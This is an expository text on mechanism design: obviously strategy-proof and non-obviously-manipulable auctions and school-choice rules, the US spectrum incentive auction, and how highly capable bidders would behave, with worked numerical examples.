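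In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, Bade and Gonczarowski (2017) identify the obviously strategy-proof rules that never choose a rate when another would be better for some members and worse for none. They call these rules dictatorships with safeguards against extremism. One member chooses freely within a central range and needs the approval of others to go outside it. Rules that always pick the lowest or the highest of the members' ideal rates belong to this class, but the rule that picks the median does not.

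Bade and Gonczarowski also show that the success of the clock auction doesn't extend beyond a single good. Suppose a bidder values a bottle of wine at 4 dollars and a violin at 10, and two clock auctions sell first the wine and then the violin. When the price of the wine reaches 3 dollars, she should stay in. But staying is not obviously dominant, because at worst she is outbid for both goods and gains nothing, whereas if she leaves, at best she gets the violin for free and gains 10 dollars. A bidder who reasons case by case knows that leaving cannot make the violin any cheaper, since the other violin bidders know nothing about the wine auction. More generally, if losers pay nothing, no OSP auction of two or more goods can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most, even if the bidders are *additive*, meaning that they value a bundle at the sum of their values for its parts.

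*Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) proves a limit on OSP auctions that use no randomness, never leave an honest bidder with a loss and never pay a bidder. With m items and n bidders, no such auction can guarantee more than a fraction 1/min(m, n) of the highest possible total value. An auctioneer can reach that fraction by selling all the items as a single lot in a clock auction. If ten bidders each want a different one of ten paintings and value it at 100 dollars, the best allocation is worth 1,000 dollars, while the single lot is worth 100 dollars to whoever wins it.

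Ten separate second-price auctions would give every bidder the right painting, and honesty would still be dominant. They are a special case of the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner for the value the other bidders lose because she takes part. Ron's limit also applies to *unit-demand* bidders, who can use only one item. VCG is exactly optimal for both kinds of bidder and takes little computation. But the limit describes the worst case, so the loss in a typical sale could be much smaller. The limit does not hold if every value must be zero, a known low amount or a known high amount. The auctioneer can then post the low amount as the price of every item and let bidders take the items they value highly before anyone takes the rest.

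Randomization greatly improves what OSP mechanisms can achieve. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, trace the earlier failures to the auctioneer's first question, which has to be asked before anything is known about the other bidders' values. Their mechanisms question a random sample of bidders and use the answers to set prices. Once the random draws are made, everyone faces an ordinary OSP mechanism, so no bidder has to reason about averages over the draws. The table gives their results as shares of the highest possible total value. With unlimited computation, VCG would achieve 100 percent in every row.

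| Bidders | Average share that their mechanism guarantees | Most that any randomised OSP mechanism can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 25% | 87.5% |
| Unit-demand | 37% | 87.5% |
| Each wants a fixed number of identical units, unknown to the auctioneer | 0.25% | 83.3% |

The gaps between the columns are wide, and Ron and Schoepflin acknowledge that the true limits are unknown. But the last column shows that some loss is unavoidable, even with randomness. For two bidders and two items, one of their mechanisms guarantees 75 percent.

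Similar losses arise when each bidder wants only one thing but the seller can't serve everyone. Suppose a hall's owner can rent it either to one large company or to many small clubs. A clock auctioneer learns what a bidder would pay only by raising the price until that bidder leaves, and may lose valuable clubs while finding out about the company. Earlier work described in *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) found that the worst-case loss in such problems grows without limit as bidders are added, if the auctioneer uses no randomness and has no prior information about values. The 2022 paper shows that with either randomness or information about the likely values, the highest possible value exceeds the value achieved by a factor that grows only with log log k, where k is the number of groups the seller could serve together without room for another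 bidder. An auctioneer with good records of past sales would therefore lose less value by using an OSP auction.

OSP doesn't seem to make the designer's own calculations much harder. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Golowich and Li, 2022) compares deciding whether a desired outcome rule has a strategy-proof mechanism with deciding whether it has an OSP one. Given a full table of payoffs, a computer can do either in time polynomial in the table's size, and can also construct an OSP mechanism when one exists. The drawback of OSP is mostly the value lost in worse allocations.

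### An auctioneer whom bidders cannot check

Obvious dominance protects bidders who can't see what the auctioneer does, as well as those who reason poorly, so even superhuman bidders can benefit from it. If they couldn't, a designer who expected only such bidders should always prefer VCG or deferred acceptance to a less efficient OSP mechanism.

Suppose Ann, who values the painting at 40 dollars, bids 40 in a sealed-bid second-price auction and Bo bids 25. The auctioneer should charge Ann 25 dollars but tells her the price is 39. Ann sees only her own bid, that she won, and the price, all of which are consistent with an honest auction in which Bo bid 39. She could easily calculate the correct price if she knew Bo's bid, but she doesn't. If she expects the auctioneer to behave like this, the auction is in effect a first-price auction, and she should bid less than 40.

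Li's second theorem deals with this problem. In it, an auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can make each one a *bilateral commitment*, which is a promise about how the auction will run that the bidder could in principle catch the auctioneer breaking. Li requires each bidder's strategy to be a best reply to anything the other bidders do and anything the auctioneer might do without breaking that promise. An outcome rule can meet this requirement exactly when it has an OSP mechanism.

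The reason is that the lookalike games of Li's first theorem also appear in his second. If the auctioneer promises only what Ann can check, he can run any game that she can't distinguish from the announced one. Honest play has to be best in all of those games, which is what obvious dominance means. More intelligence removes Ann's confusion in the first theorem, where she can't reason through the rules, but not in the second, where she can't observe which game the auctioneer is running.

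A clock doesn't guarantee Ann a fair price. After Bo leaves at 25 dollars, the auctioneer could pretend that another bidder remains and let the price climb to 39. But Ann still has no better plan than to stay until the price reaches 40. Inventing a rival is also riskier for the auctioneer here than in the sealed-bid auction, because the auctioneer doesn't know when Ann will leave and may end up with no sale.

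Feldman and colleagues discuss this as one of several attractions of clock auctions. They cite a result by Akbarpour and Li that, for a single item, the ascending clock is the only optimal auction that is both strategy-proof and *credible*, meaning that the auctioneer does best by following the announced rules. They also point out that the winner never reveals the most she would have paid. This answers part of Varian's worry about bidding programs, since the seller can't learn the winner's limit from the auction itself, though it wouldn't protect against a seller who could read the program.

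The value of obvious strategy-proofness depends on whether bidders can verify what the auctioneer does. If a trustworthy auditor checks every sealed bid, the designer can commit to the full rules and superhuman bidders can rely on VCG. Li had in mind online auctions run by brokers, where bidders may not even be able to verify that the other bidders exist.

### Coalitions

Strategy-proofness ensures that no bidder gains by lying alone, but bidders can still gain by lying together. The course notes *Incentive Reverse Auction* sketch an example in which two sellers jointly cheat a Vickrey auction. To put numbers on it, suppose a town can hire either firm C for a whole job or firms A and B for half each. The whole job would cost C 100 dollars, and each half would cost its firm 60. The town takes sealed bids, hires the cheapest combination and pays each winner the highest amount it could have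 bid and still won. If everyone is honest, C wins and receives 120 dollars. If A and B both bid zero, they win and receive 100 dollars each, because either could have bid up to 100 without losing. Each makes a profit of 40, and the town pays 200. If A had bid zero while B bid honestly, A would have received only 40 dollars and lost 20.

A falling clock prevents this. At each step the town offers each firm a lower price, and an honest firm leaves when its offer falls below its cost. If A and B agree to stay in longer, one of them must be the first to stay at a price below 60 dollars. From then on, that firm can only win at a loss. Either firm could also leave early, but then it earns nothing.

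Li proves that every OSP mechanism is *weakly group strategy-proof*, meaning that no coalition can deviate and make every member strictly better off. In any coalition that deviates, someone deviates first. At that point, the best outcome she could reach by deviating, whatever her partners do afterwards, is no better than the worst outcome she could get by playing honestly, so she can't gain.

Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, list this property among the advantages of clock auctions over Vickrey auctions when each bidder is *single-minded*. Among other things, a single-minded seller must have only one thing to sell. An earlier draft, *Deferred-Acceptance Heuristic Auctions* (2013), shows that the property holds whatever the auctioneer lets bidders see during the auction.

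A coalition can't defeat weak group strategy-proofness by reasoning better, even if its members are superhuman. But a designer can sometimes have this guarantee without OSP. Deferred acceptance is weakly group strategy-proof for the students, although it is generally not OSP, so a school district that gives up stability to get OSP gains no protection of this kind.

The theorem's guarantee is also "weak" because it excludes only collusion that makes every member of the group strictly better off. Suppose Ann values the painting at 40 dollars and Bo values it at 30. If Bo leaves the clock auction at once, Ann pays almost nothing instead of about 30 dollars. Bo gets nothing either way, so the theorem doesn't exclude this arrangement. If Ann then gives him 10 dollars, they both gain, and she is still about 20 dollars ahead. Li's theory assumes that no such payments occur. A footnote in the paper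 explains that the mechanism has to describe the entire interaction, so participants can't pay or harm one another afterwards. If the same bidders meet again, Ann can repay Bo without money by leaving early next time.

Dominant strategies can make a deal like this easier to keep. In a clock or second-price auction, Ann is still willing to pay up to 40 dollars, so if Bo breaks his promise, he can win only by paying more than the painting is worth to him. In a first-price auction, Ann benefits from the deal only if she bids low, and if she bids 1 dollar, Bo can break his promise and win the painting for 2.

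### What an open clock reveals

Colluding bidders also need to communicate and monitor one another, and an open auction can help with both. If several items are for sale at once and everyone sees who leaves which auction, Bo can stop bidding on Ann's favourite item and watch whether she stops bidding on his. If she doesn't, he can retaliate by bidding against her on another item. If bids are sealed and the auctioneer never publishes them, he learns much less about what she did.

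In a 2002 case study of earlier American spectrum auctions, Cramton and Schwartz described firms that put the number of a licence area into the last digits of a bid to tell a rival which licence to leave alone. The firms could do this because those open ascending auctions let them choose the amounts they bid. A clock auction that only lets bidders stay or leave prevents them from sending messages this way, though they may still read meaning into when a rival exits.

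OSP doesn't require bidders to see when rivals leave, so the auctioneer can hide their exits. Seeing exits helps human bidders, since live bidders in the Berlin experiment bid more accurately when they could see rivals leave. A superhuman bidder doesn't need that help to find its best strategy, so the auctioneer could hide exits without making honest play any harder. But bidders would then find it harder to tell whether the rivals pushing up the price were real.

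The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, took this approach when it bought back television licences in 2017. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, report that the FCC forbade the stations to communicate and gave them very little information. In each round, a station saw its own price and a rough indicator of how many channels were still vacant. This may have made agreements between separate owners harder, but it did nothing about owners who held several stations.

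### The US incentive auction

The buy-back was part of the FCC's incentive auction, which began in March 2016. The FCC offered each station a falling price for giving up its licence. A station that refused the current price stayed on the air, and the FCC had to find it a channel in a smaller band. When a refusal left no room in that band for another station, the FCC froze the other station's price and bought its licence at that price. For the owner of a single station, staying in until the price fell to the station's value as a business was obviously dominant.

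Doraszelski and colleagues use an example to show why this fails for larger owners. Three stations compete for one remaining channel, and the price starts at 900. Firm 1 owns station 1, worth 100 as a business, and station 3, worth 300. Firm 2 owns station 2, worth 500. If both firms are honest, Firm 2 withdraws station 2 when the price falls to 500, station 2 takes the channel, and the FCC buys the other two. But Firm 1 can withdraw station 3 at the start, so that station 3 takes the channel and the FCC has to buy stations 1 and 2 at 900.

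| | Honest bidding | Firm 1 withholds station 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations the FCC buys | 1 and 3, at 500 each | 1 and 2, at 900 each |
| Firm 1's profit | 600 | 800 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0 | 400 |
| The FCC's total payment | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Value of the station that stays on the air | 500 | 300 |

The FCC clears the same amount of spectrum in both cases, but it pays 80 percent more and a less valuable station stays on the air. Withholding is better for firm 1 than bidding honestly whenever station 2 is worth less than 600, so a superhuman bidder could choose to withhold with only a rough idea of that value.

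If the stations had three separate owners, weak group strategy-proofness would rule this plan out, because station 1's owner would gain 400 but station 3's owner would lose the profit of 200 it would have made by selling. Common ownership has the same effect as a side payment, since Firm 1 receives the gain and bears the loss, for a net gain of 200.

Such owners were common. According to *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, the four researchers' summary of their study in Microeconomic Insights, 482 owners held the 1,670 eligible stations in the main frequency band in the continental United States. Only 302 of the stations belonged to owners who had no other. Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations, most of them failing or seriously distressed, for at least 380 million dollars. They sold 19 to the FCC, mostly at a profit, and another 26 to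 other buyers soon after the auction, mostly at a loss. One would expect this pattern if the firms withheld some stations to raise the price of others, but it doesn't prove that they did.

To estimate the effect nationally, Doraszelski and colleagues worked out each station's value as a business, then simulated the auction with owners bidding honestly and with owners bidding strategically. Withholding raised total payments by 42.4 percent at the FCC's original target of 126 megahertz of spectrum, and by 13.5 percent at the 84 megahertz it eventually cleared. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as the other owners, even though they simply bid honestly.

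These figures come from simulations of a simplified auction rather than from owners' observed behavior. The simulations assume that every eligible station takes part, though fewer than half did, and that owners consider only the effects of withholding within their region. The simulated payments were well below the actual ones. When the researchers relaxed the two assumptions as far as they could, the effect of withholding grew, so they regard their estimates as conservative.

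Withholding a few stations was enough to cause large increases. To pick the right ones, an owner has to predict which other stations would no longer fit if one of its own stayed on the air. This problem was so hard that the FCC's software sometimes failed to solve it in time. A superhuman owner could make those predictions exactly.

Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule change that doesn't depend on owners being unable to manipulate the auction. The FCC scored each station on the population it served and how many other stations it interfered with, and offered higher prices to stations with higher scores. Under the proposed rule, an owner could not withdraw a low-scoring station while keeping a higher-scoring one in the auction. In simulations, the rule removed between 71 and 89 percent of the increase in payments caused by strategic withdrawals, although they are unsure whether it would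 survive a legal challenge.

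## Non-obvious manipulability

A designer who finds obvious strategy-proofness too restrictive can instead accept a rule that rewards some lies and hope that participants don't find them. Experience partly supports this hope. Hospitals in a deferred acceptance clearinghouse can sometimes hire better doctors by misreporting their preferences, yet such clearinghouses work well in practice. In a *uniform-price auction*, several identical units are sold and every winner pays the highest rejected bid for each unit. A bidder can gain by understating its demand. Governments sell bonds and search engines sell advertising slots under variants of this rule, and *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2022) reports little evidence that bidders cheat. People lie readily under other rules. Families misreport their preferences under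 the Boston mechanism, and bidders who must pay their own bids tend to bid below value.

In *Obvious manipulations*, Troyan and Morrill (2020) proposed a definition meant to separate these two groups of rules. It compares the best outcome of lying with the best outcome of telling the truth, and does the same for the worst outcomes.

### The two inequalities

The definition covers mechanisms in which each participant makes a single report. Let t be a participant's true report, b any other report she could make, R the reports of everyone else, and u her payoff, measured by her true preferences. The mechanism is *not obviously manipulable* (NOM) if, for every participant and every such t and b,

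sup u(b, R) ≤ sup u(t, R) and inf u(b, R) ≤ inf u(t, R).

The supremum is the best she could get, and the infimum the worst, over every R that the rules allow. Each is taken separately for the lie and for the truth, so the rivals' reports that are best for the lie need not be the ones that are best for the truth. If either inequality fails, b is an *obvious manipulation*.

Take the bidder who values a painting at 10 dollars. The table shows the range of her possible gains in two sealed-bid auctions.

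| Auction | Bid | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 10 (honest) | 0 | 10 |
| Second-price | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| First-price | 10 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| First-price | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof under Li's definition, but it passes both of Troyan and Morrill's comparisons, because a bid of 12 has the same best case as the honest bid and a worse worst case. In the first-price auction, the best case of a bid of 6 is better than any outcome of the honest bid, so bidding 6 is an obvious manipulation.

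Every strategy-proof mechanism is NOM. If truth-telling does at least as well as a lie against every R, it does so against the R that is best for the lie, so its best case is at least as good as the lie's. Against the R that is worst for truth-telling, the lie does no better, so the lie's worst case is no better either. The converse is false, and the rules of interest here are NOM but not strategy-proof.

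NOM doesn't depend on probabilities, so a rival's report that occurs once in a million auctions counts as much as one that occurs every day. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) presents this as an advantage, because a participant needs no beliefs about the others, and comparing extremes takes less effort than comparing expected values. Unlike Bayesian incentive compatibility, NOM also doesn't require the designer to guess the distribution of values correctly.

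### What a limited participant can identify

Troyan and Morrill prove that a profitable manipulation is obvious if and only if Li's limited participant, who knows only which outcomes each of her reports might lead to, can identify it as profitable. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan 2022) quotes their example of a neighbourhood parents' group. The parents don't understand the assignment algorithm, or nobody has explained it to them, but they have recorded the lists that families submitted and the places their children got.

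A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a student prefers school A to B and B to C. Her honest list may get her into A or C, and a certain lie may get her into B or C. The table shows two rules that fit this description.

| Others' reports | Real rule, honest list | Real rule, lie | Lookalike rule, honest list | Lookalike rule, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A | C | A | B |
| Case 2 | C | B | C | C |

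The lie is profitable in case 2 under the real rule but never under the lookalike. The parents' group has the same records either way, so it cannot tell whether the lie ever works. Such a lookalike exists because the lie's best case, B, is no better than A, and the worst case is C for both lists. In general, if both inequalities hold, one can construct a lookalike in which the truth never does worse than the lie, by pairing the truth's best outcome with each outcome of the lie, and the lie's worst outcome with each outcome of the truth.

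No such construction is possible for an obvious manipulation. If the lie could lead to A and the truth only to B or C, which are both worse, then whenever the lie led to A, the truth would lead to B or C. The group could be certain that lying sometimes gives a better outcome, without knowing when.

An agent that knows only the possible outcomes of each report can be certain only that an obvious manipulation sometimes beats telling the truth. The manipulation may still be a bad idea on average. The theorem also doesn't show that people will overlook the other manipulations. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) makes this an explicit behavioural assumption by supposing that participants lie only when a lie is obvious. That may be a fair description of many families and some bidders, but not of a superhuman bidder, which can work out the outcome of each of its possible reports against every combination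 of reports from the others.

### Which mechanisms are obviously manipulable

Troyan and Morrill use the definition to sort the common rules that are not strategy-proof. The table gives the reasons briefly, and the entries on matching need a little more explanation.

| Mechanism | Obviously manipulable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Yes | An honest bid never earns anything, while a lower bid may |
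| Pay-as-bid auction of several units | Yes | The same is true of each unit |
| Boston mechanism | Yes | Ranking a safe school first can guarantee a seat that an honest list may lose |
| Uniform-price auction | No | An honest bidder may get every unit it wants for free, and rivals can outbid a liar as easily as an honest bidder |
| School-proposing deferred acceptance | No | An honest list may win the favourite school, and no lie improves on the worst school an honest student risks |
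| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) | No | The same |

Banu, the student in the earlier Boston example, missed a seat at Y because she honestly ranked X first. If her priority at Y is high enough to secure a seat there in the first round, ranking Y first guarantees her second choice, whereas an honest list may leave her with her last choice. A parents' group with a few years of records would know this.

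School-proposing deferred acceptance has profitable lies too, but they are harder to see. Schools offer their seats in order of priority, and each student holds the best offer so far. Suppose schools X and Y have one seat each. Ada prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X gives Ben priority and Y gives Ada priority. If both students are honest, X offers its seat to Ben, Y offers its seat to Ada, and neither gets a better offer, so both end up with their second choice. If Ada lists only X, she turns down Y, which then offers its seat to Ben. Ben leaves X for Y, and X offers its seat to Ada.

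Comparing the best and worst cases doesn't reveal this. An honest list can also get Ada into X if Ben lists only Y, so the lie's best case is no better. Its worst case is no seat, which is what she gets if Ben prefers X and keeps it. Suppose that X is worth 10 to Ada, Y is worth 6 and no seat is worth nothing. Suppose also that she is sure Ben will list both schools, which rules out the honest list's best case. The honest list is then worth 6. If Ada thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Ben prefers Y, the lie is worth 9 on average, and it is the better choice whenever that chance exceeds 60 percent.

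Troyan describes a more general result that covers every *stable-dominating* mechanism, meaning one whose outcome is either stable or at least as good for every student as some stable outcome. EADA is one of them because it starts from the deferred acceptance outcome and removes some of its inefficiency without making any student worse off. In the best case, nobody else wants an honest student's favourite school, so she gets it. For the worst case, suppose rivals with higher priority can fill all the schools an honest student prefers to school W. If each rival's first choice is the school where they would take a seat, they can fill the same seats whatever list she submits, so no lie can guarantee her anything better than W.

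Like obvious strategy-proofness, non-obvious manipulability (NOM) can depend on a mechanism's format. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* extends the definition to mechanisms with several moves, and gives a cake-cutting procedure that is NOM but becomes obviously manipulable if the questions participants answer are changed slightly.

### How much the definition lets through

NOM can be very easy to satisfy, as voting shows most clearly. Suppose 101 people elect one of three candidates, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If 100 of them all vote for the same candidate, that candidate wins whatever the remaining voter does. So however she votes, her best case is that her favourite wins and her worst case is that her least favourite wins, which means no manipulation is obvious.

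But tactical voting is well known. If the others split evenly between her second and third choices, a vote for her favourite leaves a tie, while a vote for her second choice makes that candidate win. An ordinary voter who reads the polls can see this. The argument works for any voting rule under which a single voter can't overturn the agreement of all the others. It can fail when there are few voters and many candidates. Aziz and Lam, whose work Archbold and colleagues summarise, show that whether some voting rules are obviously manipulable depends on how the number of candidates compares with the number of voters.

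Similarly, in the allocation problems studied in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026), NOM cannot distinguish among the reasonable mechanisms under a mild assumption about which preferences people may have. When nearly every mechanism passes, we learn little from a pass about how often a mechanism rewards lies or how large the rewards are, and a superhuman bidder would calculate both.

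### Rank-minimising mechanisms

Many school districts publish how many students got their first choice, their second choice and so on. A *rank-minimising* mechanism targets these figures directly by collecting everyone's ranked list and picking an assignment with the lowest average rank, where a first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 2, and so on. Teach For America, which sends college graduates to teach in American schools, considers the distribution of ranks when it makes its assignments. Troyan cites Featherstone's proof that no strategy-proof rule based on ranked lists can satisfy *rank efficiency*, a version of efficiency that takes this distribution into account.

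Troyan shows that the rank-minimising mechanism is nevertheless NOM. An honest student can get her favourite school if the others all want to go elsewhere. She never does worse than K, the first school on her list at which the schools counted so far have enough seats for everyone. If she did, one of the schools down to K would have an empty seat, and moving her there would lower the average rank. If she lies and everyone else submits the same false list, the students fill the schools from the top of that list, and any student may get any of the filled seats because the lists are identical. At least one of those seats must be at K or a school she likes less, because the schools she prefers to K don't have enough seats for everyone. The lie's worst case is therefore no better than K.

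This argument treats every assignment with the lowest average as possible, which is true if the mechanism picks one of them at random. If the mechanism breaks ties by a fixed rule, whether it is NOM depends on that rule.

A small example shows what is missed by comparing only the best and worst cases. Ada, Ben and Cleo are competing for places at X, Y and Z, which have one seat each. Ada's true preference order is X, Y, Z, and she knows that Ben's is the same. She considers reporting X, Z, Y instead.

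| Cleo's list | Ada honest (X, Y, Z) | Ada lies (X, Z, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Z, Y, X | X or Y, with equal chance | X for certain |
| X, Y, Z | X, Y or Z, with equal chance | Z for certain |

When Cleo wants Z, Ada and Ben both want X, and one of them has to take Y. Ada's lie makes Y look like a bad assignment for her, so the mechanism gives Y to Ben and X to her. When Cleo also wants X, somebody has to take Z, and the mechanism gives it to Ada because she has claimed to mind it less than the others do. The truthful report and the lie both have X as the best case and Z as the worst, so the lie is not an obvious manipulation. If Ada values X at 10, Y at 5 and Z at 0, she does better on average by lying when the chance that Cleo wants Z is above two thirds.

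*The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022) estimates that a student who misreports her preferences to a rank-minimising mechanism improves by less than one place on her list when preferences are random, and by less than two places in the paper's admissions data. It adds that such lies are risky, and that cognitively limited participants can't manipulate the mechanism because it is NOM. This last claim goes further than Troyan and Morrill's theorem. Limited participants can't be sure from the best and worst cases that a lie will ever help, but they can still stumble on one that does or copy it from someone else. The claim gives no reassurance about a superhuman participant, which can weigh the risk of lying against even a one-place improvement.

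Students' lack of information about each other is a better reason to expect honesty here. Troyan reports that Nikzad proved that the rank-minimising mechanism is Bayesian incentive-compatible when every ranking is equally likely for every student. A superhuman student who knew nothing more about the others would have no reason to lie. Ada could gain only because she knew Ben's list and had a good idea of Cleo's.

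### Demand reduction

The uniform-price auction is the most important NOM rule for bidders with software, since sellers already use variants of it for bonds and advertising. Bidders who misreport in it usually do so through *demand reduction*, bidding below value on later units to lower the price of the units they win.

Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical units, and winners pay the highest rejected bid for each unit. Bidder A values each unit at 10. Bidder B wants only one unit and bids 8. If A honestly bids 10 for each unit, it wins both, pays 8 for each, and earns 4. If A instead bids 10 for one unit and 0 for the other, A and B win one unit each. The highest rejected bid is then A's own 0, so A gets its unit for free and earns 10.

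| What the others bid | A bids (10, 10) | A bids (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| B bids 1 | 18 | 10 |
| B bids 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B bids 8 | 4 | 10 |
| B bids 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Rivals enter two bids above 10 | 0 | 0 |

If A reports honestly, its best-case profit is close to 20, when B bids next to nothing. No report can do better than winning both units for free. A's worst-case profit is 0, when rivals outbid it on both units, and no other report has a better worst case because rivals can still outbid A. Demand reduction therefore improves neither the best case nor the worst case, so it doesn't count as an obvious manipulation, although it more than doubles A's profit in the case that A may think most likely.

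If B bids b, where b is below 10, honesty earns A 2 × (10 − b) and the lie always earns 10. The lie is therefore better on average when A expects B's bid to be above 5.

| A's belief about B's bid | Expected profit from (10, 10) | Expected profit from (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Uniform on 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uniform on 5 to 10 | 5 | 10 |

The middle row has a curious property. If B's bid is uniform on 0 to 10, A expects 10 whatever its second bid is. Let the second bid be s. With probability s/10, B bids less than s, and A wins both units at B's price, for an average gain of 20 − s. With probability (10 − s)/10, B bids more, and A wins one unit at a price of s, for a gain of 10 − s. The expected profit is

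(s/10) × (20 − s) + ((10 − s)/10) × (10 − s) = 10.

Raising s makes A more likely to win a second unit, but it also raises the price A pays when it wins only one. Under this belief the two effects cancel exactly, but under the other two beliefs they don't. A superhuman bidder that thinks B's bid lies between 5 and 10 will bid zero for the second unit and double its expected profit, while one that thinks B's bid lies between 0 and 5 will bid truthfully.

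Lying can reduce a bidder's earnings if the belief behind the lie is wrong. If A reduces its demand because it expects B to bid at least 5, but B bids 1, then A earns 10 when it could have earned 18.

The classification of demand reduction as a non-obvious manipulation also depends on the last row of the first table. Suppose the auctioneer lets B submit only one bid and admits no one else. A bid of (10, 0) then always wins A one unit for free, for a profit of 10, while an honest A can earn as little as 0 if B bids 10 or more. The lie's worst case is now better than honesty's, so the lie becomes an obvious manipulation. It was non-obvious before only because a rival might want two units and pay more than 10 for each. If A puts the chance of that at 1 percent and otherwise expects B's bid to be uniform on 5 to 10, A's expected profit is 4.95 from honesty and 9.90 from the lie. The possibility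 of such a rival hardly affects A's calculation, but it changes how the auction is classified.

This also limits a defence of NOM that doesn't assume bidders reason poorly. A bidder with no idea what its rivals will do might choose a report with the best worst case. If the mechanism is NOM, the truth is always such a report, however clever the bidder, but other reports may be too. In the open version of this auction, the worst case of (10, 0) is also zero, so even a bidder that cares only about the worst case has no reason to prefer honesty.

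### An obvious manipulation that doesn't pay

A mechanism can also be obviously manipulable even though truthful reporting is an equilibrium. In the earlier auction, the winner pays half of the winning report. This auction is Bayesian incentive-compatible when Ann's and Bo's values are independent and uniform, here between 0 and 1.

The rule is also obviously manipulable. Ann pays half her report whenever she wins, so if her value is v, an honest report gains her at most v/2. Any lower report r gains her v − r/2 in the best case, which is more.

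| Ann's report | Best case | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.20 | 40% | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.060 |
| 0.02 | 0.39 | 2% | 0.008 |

The worst case is zero in every row, since Bo may always outbid her. As she lowers her bid, her best case improves but her average earnings fall. A person who compares only best and worst cases would therefore be drawn to a lie that lowers their average earnings. A superhuman bidder accounts for the chance of winning and reports 0.4.

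Bayesian incentive compatibility and NOM do not imply each other. The half-payment auction is Bayesian incentive-compatible but obviously manipulable. The uniform-price auction is NOM, but it is not Bayesian incentive-compatible if B's value is usually between 5 and 10, because a well-informed A then gains by lying even when B is honest. People who look only at best and worst cases are more likely to bid truthfully in the uniform-price auction. Superhuman bidders would instead report truthfully in the half-payment auction and reduce their demand in the uniform-price auction, provided they know the true distribution of values and expect one another to be honest.

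## Designs that rely on bidders comparing only best and worst cases

Troyan and Morrill used non-obvious manipulability (NOM) to classify existing rules, such as uniform-price auctions and school-proposing deferred acceptance. Other researchers have since used it to design new ones. If bidders lie only when a lie improves their best or worst case, a designer can give up strategy-proofness and perhaps collect more money, complete more trades or place students in schools they like better. The proofs of these gains assume honest reports, so a designer who expects superhuman bidders has to work out the gains again without that assumption.

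### Auctions with a golden ticket

Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, but pays nothing if the other bids 0. A tie means no sale.

This rule is NOM. In the best case, the rival bids 0 and an honest bidder with a value of 0.8 wins for free, gaining 0.8. No lie can gain the bidder more. In the worst case, the honest bidder gains nothing, and any lie can do at least as badly because the rival can always block a win. An ordinary first-price auction is not NOM, although the two rules differ only when a bidder bids exactly 0.

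Now suppose the rival bids honestly and its value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so it has no chance of bidding exactly 0. A superhuman bidder with a value of 0.8 that bids b wins with probability b and gains 0.8 − b when it wins. Its expected gain is b × (0.8 − b), which is 0 for the honest bid of 0.8 and peaks at 0.16 for a bid of 0.4.

Making the free win more common would not give the bidder a reason to prefer honesty. If the rival bid 0 half the time, every positive bid would win the free item as often as the honest bid, and 0.4 would still be the best bid against the rival's other bids. The free win only makes the best case of honesty as good as that of the best lie.

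The table shows the seller's results when both values are uniform from 0 to 1. In the middle row, the superhuman bidder knows that its rival is honest.

| Bidders | Average revenue | How often the bidder with the lower value wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.67 | Never |
| One honest, one superhuman | 0.54 | 25% |
| Both superhuman, in equilibrium | 0.33 | Never |

In the last row, each bidder bids half its value, as it would in a first-price auction. A second-price auction would also bring in 0.33 on average, so the seller has given up strategy-proofness without raising more revenue on average.

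*Willy Wonka Mechanisms* turns the idea behind this rule into a general method. A *golden ticket* is a combination of rivals' bids at which a bidder wins for free, and a *wooden spoon* is a combination at which it loses. The paper considers auctions in which each bidder either wins or loses, no honest bidder loses money, and the seller never pays a bidder. Suppose such an auction also guarantees that the total value it achieves and the revenue it raises are each at least some positive fraction of the highest possible value. Then it is NOM exactly when every possible bid has both a golden ticket and a wooden spoon.

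Without the golden ticket, a bidder could improve her best case by underbidding. Suppose she always pays at least 5 dollars when she reports her value honestly and wins. If she bids 4 and the others bid zero, the auction must give her the item, or it would produce no value, and it can't charge her more than 4. Underbidding is then an obvious manipulation. The wooden spoon is needed because a bidder who won whatever the others did could bid very little and be sure of a bargain.

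A designer who wants revenue can therefore charge winners their full bids in almost every case and hand out golden tickets as rarely as possible. The paper's auction picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges every winner its bid, except that the lowest winning bidder pays nothing when the number of winners reaches its maximum, τ. The seller collects at least a fraction 1 − 1/τ of the winners' total reported value, which is 90 percent when τ is ten and 50 percent when τ is two. If the seller can only find an allocation worth at least a fraction α of the best one, the guarantee falls to α(1 − 1/τ) of the highest possible total reported value.

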